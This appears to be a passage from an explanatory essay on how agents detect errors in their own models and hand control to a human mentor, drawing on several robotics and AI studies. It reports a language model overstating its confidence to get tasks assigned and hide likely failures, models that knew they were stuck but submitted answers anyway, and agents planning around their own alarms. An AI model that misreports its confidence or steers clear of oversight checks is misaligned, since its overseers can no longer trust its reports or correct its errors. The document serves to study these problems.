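If the margin falls by at most $L=2$ mm per kilogram, a measured margin of 20 mm at 5 kg means that any load up to 15 kg is safe. The robot tries 15 kg and measures 8 mm, which by the same rule allows loads up to 19 kg. The margin actually falls by 1.2 mm per kilogram until the load reaches 18 kg, when a support gives way, so the bridge collapses when the robot loads 19 kg.

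A more cautious assumption, $L=4$, makes the robot take smaller steps. It safely tests 10, 13.5, 16 and 17.7 kg, then collapses the bridge at 18.9 kg. In both cases the measurements showed a constant slope of 1.2, well within the assumed limit. Two measurements that differed by more than $L$ allowed would have shown that it was too small, but no measurements could show that it was large enough for loads the robot hadn't tried.

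Safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for this kind of expansion, usually replaces the single slope with a statistical model of the margin, which allows for noisy measurements. Its confidence bounds still hold only if the true margin is about as smooth as the model assumes. Hu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their simulations. They calculated the limits on their test signal from current estimates of the system, and the disturbances exceeded those limits mostly at the start, when the estimates were worst. Tighter limits led to larger early violations.

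If the bridge's builder had posted a limit of 12 kg, either robot could have stopped at that weight. The limit comes from knowledge of the supports, which isn't in any record of lighter loads.

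## Using self-diagnosis to decide when to hand over control

The robot that tested heavier and heavier loads had no warning that the bridge's support was about to give way. An agent with a mentor can also look for signs that its model is wrong and hand over control when it finds them. This helps only if the signs appear in time and the handover does not hide them again.

### The parts of a trigger

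A designer who writes a trigger has to decide five things:

- What to measure. The delivery robot could compare its predictions with results, measure how far its hypotheses disagree, or count how often it has been in a similar situation.
- Which data to use. A check on the last 20 trips reacts quickly but forgets old failures. A check on all trips remembers them but can bury a few bad crossings under thousands of good corridor trips.
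- Where to set the threshold. In the corridor, the robot expects to lose 4 parcels in 20. If it hands over at 7 losses, about 9% of batches of 20 will cause a false alarm. At 10 losses only 0.3% will, but a real fault then has to do more damage before anyone hears of it.
- Who takes over. The porter might drive, the robot might stop and wait, or it might carry on by another route.
- What ends the handover. It could end after a fixed time, when the check passes again, or when a person says so.

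The rule an agent uses to decide when to hand over control can matter more than how well it measures its model's errors. For example, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defers to a mentor when it expects the mentor to earn more reward than it would, so a badly fitting model makes it defer only if the misfit changes that comparison.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger for a robot arm that infers a person's preferences from how she moves it. The arm's hypotheses are about those preferences rather than the physical world, but they can be misspecified in the same way. For example, they might cover only distances to the table and to a laptop, when she cares about keeping a coffee cup away from her body.

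The arm assumes that a person tends to choose movements $u$ that cost little according to her true preferences $\theta$:

$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)} .$$

Robots usually treat $\beta$ as a fixed number that describes how careful people are. Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with $\theta$. Suppose one of two possible movements has a cost 1 unit lower than the other under some hypothesis. If the person picks the lower-cost movement 90% of the time, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If she picks each half the time, the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero, and the hypothesis explains nothing about her behaviour. The arm signals a problem if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$ for *every* hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian learner would instead settle on whichever hypothesis fits best, even if it fits poorly.

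Bobu and colleagues suggest two responses to the flag. When a person and a robot carry something together, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant. When the robot is working alone and someone pushes it, it can ignore the push and continue. The same measurement therefore gives the person more control in one design and less in the other.

Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm's hypotheses covered avoiding the laptop but not protecting the person's body. When people were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they were protecting their own bodies, confidence was low for every hypothesis. In a later study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. When the corrections concerned something outside its hypotheses, the arm that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly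 closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. The two did equally well when the hypotheses covered what people were correcting.

The trigger failed when people started from a different position. Some of those who moved the cup away from their bodies now also moved it away from the laptop, and the arm inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The trigger also gave something close to a false alarm when people were asked to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, while the arm's formula favoured lowering it at once, so a single demonstration often seemed to fit the arm's hypotheses poorly. Bobu and colleagues expect the first problem to get worse as robots consider more hypotheses, because at least one hypothesis will usually fit any single input. They think only much more varied input can reveal that no hypothesis fits all of it.

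### Errors that raise no alarm

If the robot never crosses the bridge, the absence of an alarm is no evidence about its model of the bridge, and rare crossings help less than one might expect. Suppose the robot crosses on one trip in 100, chosen at random, and has a perfect test that detects the error at the first crossing. The chance that it completes 100 trips without an alarm is still

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37 ,$$

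because in 37% of such runs it never crosses. If the designer thought at first that the model was as likely to be wrong as right, 100 quiet trips should lower the probability of an error only to 27%. It takes about 300 to bring it below 5%.

A real test does worse. In case A, the likelihood ratio can't reach the alarm threshold of 20 until at least two parcels are lost, so the alarm doesn't go off in about 85% of 100-trip runs, even if the robot knows exactly which rival model to compare with its own.

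The points above follow from arithmetic, but experiments can show how the choice of data affects a trigger in practice. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn in a simulator which lacks some feature of the real world. In its example, a car trained in a driving simulator without ambulances treats an ambulance like any other large vehicle and confidently keeps driving. The agent cannot learn the right action, because two situations that need different actions look the same to it, but it might learn to ask for help in both.

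A situation $s$ in the agent's representation is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like $s$. One bad result therefore proves that $s$ is a blind spot, but $s$ could still be one after any number of good results. For example, if one large vehicle in 50 is an ambulance, the agent has a 13% chance of meeting no ambulances among 100 large vehicles.

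The researchers trained a classifier to predict the agent's blind spots from the feedback of expert programs. An expert could judge the agent's choices in randomly selected situations, perform the task itself and then review the points where the agent would have acted differently, or watch the agent and correct it. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to serious mistakes.

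In the game Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the "real" version, the agent should avoid some of the fruit but cannot tell which. The table gives the classifier's F1 score in situations the feedback had not covered. This score combines the share of the classifier's warnings that are right with the share of blind spots it finds, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
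|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Expert's demonstrations, reviewed | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections of the agent | 0.46 | 0.52 |

An expert moves away from bad fruit early, so his demonstrations contain few situations close to it. The agent moves towards all fruit and ends up in those situations. Corrections from a lenient expert work better because he lets the agent get close to bad fruit before he steps in.

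Ramakrishnan and colleagues also used the classifier as a trigger. In a version of Flappy Bird, the agent should fly low near copper pipes but cannot tell copper from steel. It asked the expert for an action whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. These are the results with a lenient expert:

| Trigger learned from | Share of steps on which it asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | 0% | −316 |
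| Demonstrations, reviewed | 5% | −373 |
| Demonstrations, every difference counted as an error | 23% | −186 |
| Corrections | 14% | −125 |
| None, always asks | 100% | 13 |

The trigger learned from reviewed demonstrations scored lower than having no trigger. The review had correctly marked the agent's first actions as acceptable, so the agent did not ask for help then, and it flew high into a region the expert had never visited. Leaving out the review made the information worse but improved the trigger, because the agent asked early enough to stay on the expert's path. Even the best trigger recovered only 58% of the difference in score between never asking and always asking.

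The two games are simple, and real people do not comment on randomly chosen situations, as the researchers acknowledge. But the cause of the bias isn't limited to games. A skilled mentor avoids the places where a less skilled agent would get into trouble, so a trigger trained on the mentor's record has little chance of recognising those places.

### Alarms that come too late

A planner tends to choose actions that its model overrates. If the trigger compares predictions with results, it can't detect the error until the planner has tried such an action, and the first try can already cause harm. In case A, the robot has a 70% chance of losing a parcel on its first crossing, and no check on results can warn it beforehand. Sometimes the result also comes too late for a handover to help. If the alarm goes off while the bridge is giving way, the porter can't save the robot by taking control.

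Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, describe a system that works this way, called CMAX. It plans with a fixed model and compares every result with what the model predicted. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it adds that situation and action to a list and plans around them from then on. It never corrects the model. The planner's cost for a step becomes

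$$\tilde c(s,a)=\begin{cases}|\mathbb{S}| & \text{if }(s,a)\text{ is on the list},\\ c(s,a) & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

where $|\mathbb{S}|$ is the number of possible states. An ordinary step costs at most 1, so even a path through every state costs no more than one listed step. The robot will therefore try every other way to its goal before repeating an action that surprised it. No person takes over, and nothing ever leaves the list.

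If there is always a path to the goal that avoids the listed actions, CMAX is guaranteed to reach it. With complete planning at every step, it needs at most $|\mathbb{S}|(|\mathcal{X}|+1)$ steps, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of actions the model gets wrong. With limited planning, the bound is $|\mathbb{S}|^2$. In one test, a two-armed PR2 robot had to move a dumbbell past a box, using a model in which the dumbbell was light. The arm could not lift it over the box, so CMAX listed the failed lifts and carried the dumbbell behind the box instead. With 8,000 states, the limited-planning bound was 64 million steps, but the robot took 36, compared with 26 for an object that really was light.

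In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX reached the goal in 16 of 20 trials. Two planners that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 3 and 10 trials, and a planner that knew about the obstacles succeeded in 17. CMAX can put an action on the list after a single surprise, which takes fewer attempts than learning what the action really does.

The robot still had to fail once for each action on the list. These failures did little harm here because a robot with a blocked gripper or an overloaded arm can try something else. CMAX assumes that a path to the goal always remains, so it doesn't protect against traps such as a bridge that collapses at the first crossing.

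The list also leaves errors in the model uncorrected, including errors that make an action look worse than it is. In a simulated grid with patches of ice, one sideways move on ice carries the robot two squares instead of one. That could be a shortcut, but CMAX penalises it because the model did not predict it. When 80% of the grid was icy, CMAX took about 2,900 steps on average, compared with 2,200 for a planner that corrected its model and 1,000 for a learner that did not plan with a model. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a door with a spring that the model leaves out. The model mispredicts every way of opening the door, so CMAX would not get through in a reasonable time.

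### Alarms that clear themselves

Suppose the robot's designer froze its model before deployment, so it keeps predicting 95% for the bridge whatever happens. The robot hands control to the porter if its losses in the last 20 trips exceed the predicted number by six or more. The porter then drives for 20 trips, always through the corridor. If those trips go as predicted, the robot takes over again.

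Starting from a normal record, the robot loses its seventh parcel after about ten crossings, which sets off the alarm. The porter then makes 20 trips through the corridor, and the delivery rate matches the model's prediction of 80%. The check passes, so the robot resumes and goes straight back to the bridge, which its model still rates above the corridor. Over 1,000 trips, it raises about 33 alarms, makes about 333 crossings and loses about 167 more parcels than if it had stayed in the corridor.

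The alarms and the passed checks in this example are all correct. The mistake is using the passed checks to cancel the alarms. The handover replaced the data that exposed the error with data from the porter's trips, which contain no information about the bridge.

A robot that refits its model after each trip would escape this loop, since its estimate for the bridge would fall. It would stay in the loop if its model could not represent the cause of its failures. For example, a robot whose model ignores the weather might hand over control after failing on a wet ramp and resume after a run of dry days.

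Only argument supports the case for this failure, since none of the systems described in this section was tested for it. CMAX cannot fail this way because its list never shrinks. Adaptive controllers that alternate between good control and bursts, and agents that switch back and forth between models, follow similar cycles, but no person takes control in either. A simple experiment would pair a deployed agent that has a known fault with a mentor who avoids the place where the fault shows, and count how often the agent gets control back and fails again.

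### Planning around the alarm

Handovers usually take up someone's time, so a designer may penalize the agent for each one to keep it from asking constantly. Suppose the robot predicts that 88% of parcels will arrive if they go by a new goods lift and 80% if they go through the corridor. Its hypotheses make conflicting predictions about the lift, so choosing it always triggers a handover. The porter would deliver the same 88%, but the designer subtracts 0.1 from the score for his time. The lift then scores 0.78 and the corridor 0.80. The robot takes the corridor every day, so its record shows no alarms even though its hypotheses still conflict about the lift.

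The robot hasn't deceived anybody, and avoiding an uncertain lift may be what the designer wants. But the lack of alarms now reflects the robot's choice of route, not the quality of its model. If the lift would deliver 95%, nobody will find out, because the robot doesn't use it. A planner may also find a route where its model is wrong and the alarm is insensitive to the error, for the same reason that planners find plans whose uncertainty they underestimate.

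An agent can plan around an alarm only if it can predict it. A planner that fully trusts its model expects to pass any check that compares predictions with results, apart from chance false alarms, so it has little reason to avoid such a check. It can predict an alarm based on disagreement or coverage, because it can calculate both before it acts. It can also learn from experience that handovers tend to follow crossings.

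No study described here has measured a planner acting to avoid setting off its own alarm. The closest evidence comes from *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), which models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other to the user, who decides whether to give it the task. The user sees how the agent performs only if she gives it the task, so an agent that expects to fail can keep the failure off its record by getting her to turn it down.

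The theory covers two rounds, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either. If the user believed that all reports were honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent would then overstate its confidence, because it would face no penalty for doing so.

The agent does have something to lose if one failure would cost it the user's trust. Let $\delta$ be the weight it gives to the present fee, $1-\delta$ the weight it gives to the next one, and $\rho^-$ its chance of success on a hard task. Against a user who accepts only confident reports, it claims high confidence on every hard task if

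$$\delta>(1-\delta)(1-\rho^-).$$

The left side is the fee it gains now, and the right side is the later fee times the chance of failing and losing it. With $\rho^-=0.2$, it always bluffs when $\delta$ is above 0.44 and bluffs on some hard tasks when $\delta$ is below that.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. Averaged over 100 combinations of user beliefs and $\delta$, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and understated its confidence on only about 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. In a second test, it had to estimate its own chance of answering mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points in the game. Its reports also became less useful in the game for telling right answers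 from wrong ones, because the difference in average confidence between the two fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

A reward for being relied on can distort a self-diagnosis even when the agent has the right information. The experiment is weaker evidence that agents avoid tasks to hide their errors. The model's reports mostly got it assigned tasks it would fail, which exposed its failures instead of hiding them. When it did report low confidence on a hard task, we can't tell from the report whether it was being honest or protecting its record.

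A user cannot fully correct for such distortion. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusts the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the model distorts its reports, she could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the rest of the information.

### Language models that don't ask

Many language-model agents have no separate trigger for handing over control. The model itself decides when to ask a person a question, and it can do so at any time. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database querying. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task, creating 1,131 gaps in total. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without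 defining "quick". The agent could ask for help through a tool, which returned the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise returned a message that the question was irrelevant.

The table gives the share of tasks each model completed when allowed three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Tasks | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
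|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The completion rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. If it finds each of four gaps independently 61% of the time, it finds all four on only 14% of attempts. At 90%, it would find all four 66% of the time. The last column is the better measure, and there the models still missed most of the gaps in software tasks. Also, only 26% to 57% of the questions they asked were about a real gap.

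The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked from wrong assumptions, so having the tool barely changed their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as problems of alignment, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Detecting a problem and handing over control because of it are therefore separate skills, and a trigger for handing over needs both.

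The agents also had to start work to find out what they didn't know. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the written database task but not look at the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. An agent that checked its understanding only once, before starting, would have missed most of them.

Training can make a model better at asking about gaps. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on either database or software tasks also helped with the other. But the training needed a list of the gaps, which the researchers had because they had created the gaps themselves. Nobody has such a list of the errors in a deployed agent's world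 model. The four large models have also been superseded, and newer ones may ask more readily.

### What better triggers cost

The agent can hand over control before it acts if it has too little data, so that it doesn't discover errors only by suffering their consequences. The robot would count how often it or the porter had crossed the bridge in similar conditions and would not cross alone until the count was high enough.

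This can take a lot of the mentor's time. If the porter crosses $n$ times and the bridge never gives way, we can be 95% confident that the chance of collapse is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 crossings. If each combination of wet or dry weather and light or heavy parcels needs its own count, it takes about 1,200. If the porter never uses the bridge, the count stays at zero and the robot never crosses, so a better route may stay unused, as in case B.

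The count also depends on which situations the robot treats as similar. The car that can't recognise ambulances would report thousands of encounters with large vehicles, and a robot without a scale would count heavy parcels together with light ones. In both cases, the missing distinction makes the model wrong and also keeps the coverage trigger off. CMAX needs a similarity measure too, because in large problems it penalises the same action in every state within a set distance of a surprise. When Vemula and colleagues varied this distance in the pushing task, a large distance made the robot avoid actions that the model predicted correctly, and a small one made it fail more often before it had found the errors. They had to choose the distance separately for each task.

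A much cheaper step is to report coverage with every clean result. "No alarms in 1,000 trips" sounds reassuring, but "no alarms in 1,000 trips, none of them over the bridge" tells the designer what the check could not have found. The report can go further and state how good the record shows the bridge to be. If every crossing so far has succeeded, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is:

| Crossings, all successful | Lower limit on the success rate |
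|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

These limits assume that future crossings will resemble past ones, so any mistake in the similarity measure carries over to the limits. A report also has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

Keeping the alarm on until a person turns it off prevents the robot from clearing its own alarms. In the 1,000-trip example, the robot would then make about ten crossings instead of 333 and lose about 5 extra parcels instead of 167. However, false alarms would also last longer. If one occurs after every 500 trips and a person takes 20 trips' worth of time to deal with it, the porter drives on about 4% of trips. Before clearing an alarm, the person needs to see what has changed about the bridge, the model or the robot's permission to cross. If he clears it because the last 20 trips went well, he repeats the robot's mistake.

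Silence and avoidance both arise because the agent's policy chooses the data for the check, so the most direct remedy is to take away some of that choice. The designer could have the porter make a crossing on one trip in 100, picked by a random draw that the robot can't influence. With a perfect test, this would reveal an error within 300 trips about 95% of the time, whatever routes the robot planned. Random situations also produced by far the best detector in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' Catcher experiment. Unlike probing by the agent, these checks don't rely on the agent's model to choose what to test.

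Random checks bring back the danger that the agent avoided by being cautious. If a porter refuses to cross a bridge because he thinks it is unsafe, his refusal should count as a warning, not a missing data point. If he doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe, a random check may send him onto it. A designer can let a person leave out the checks that look dangerous. This makes the remaining checks safer but gives no information about the places where an error would do the most damage.
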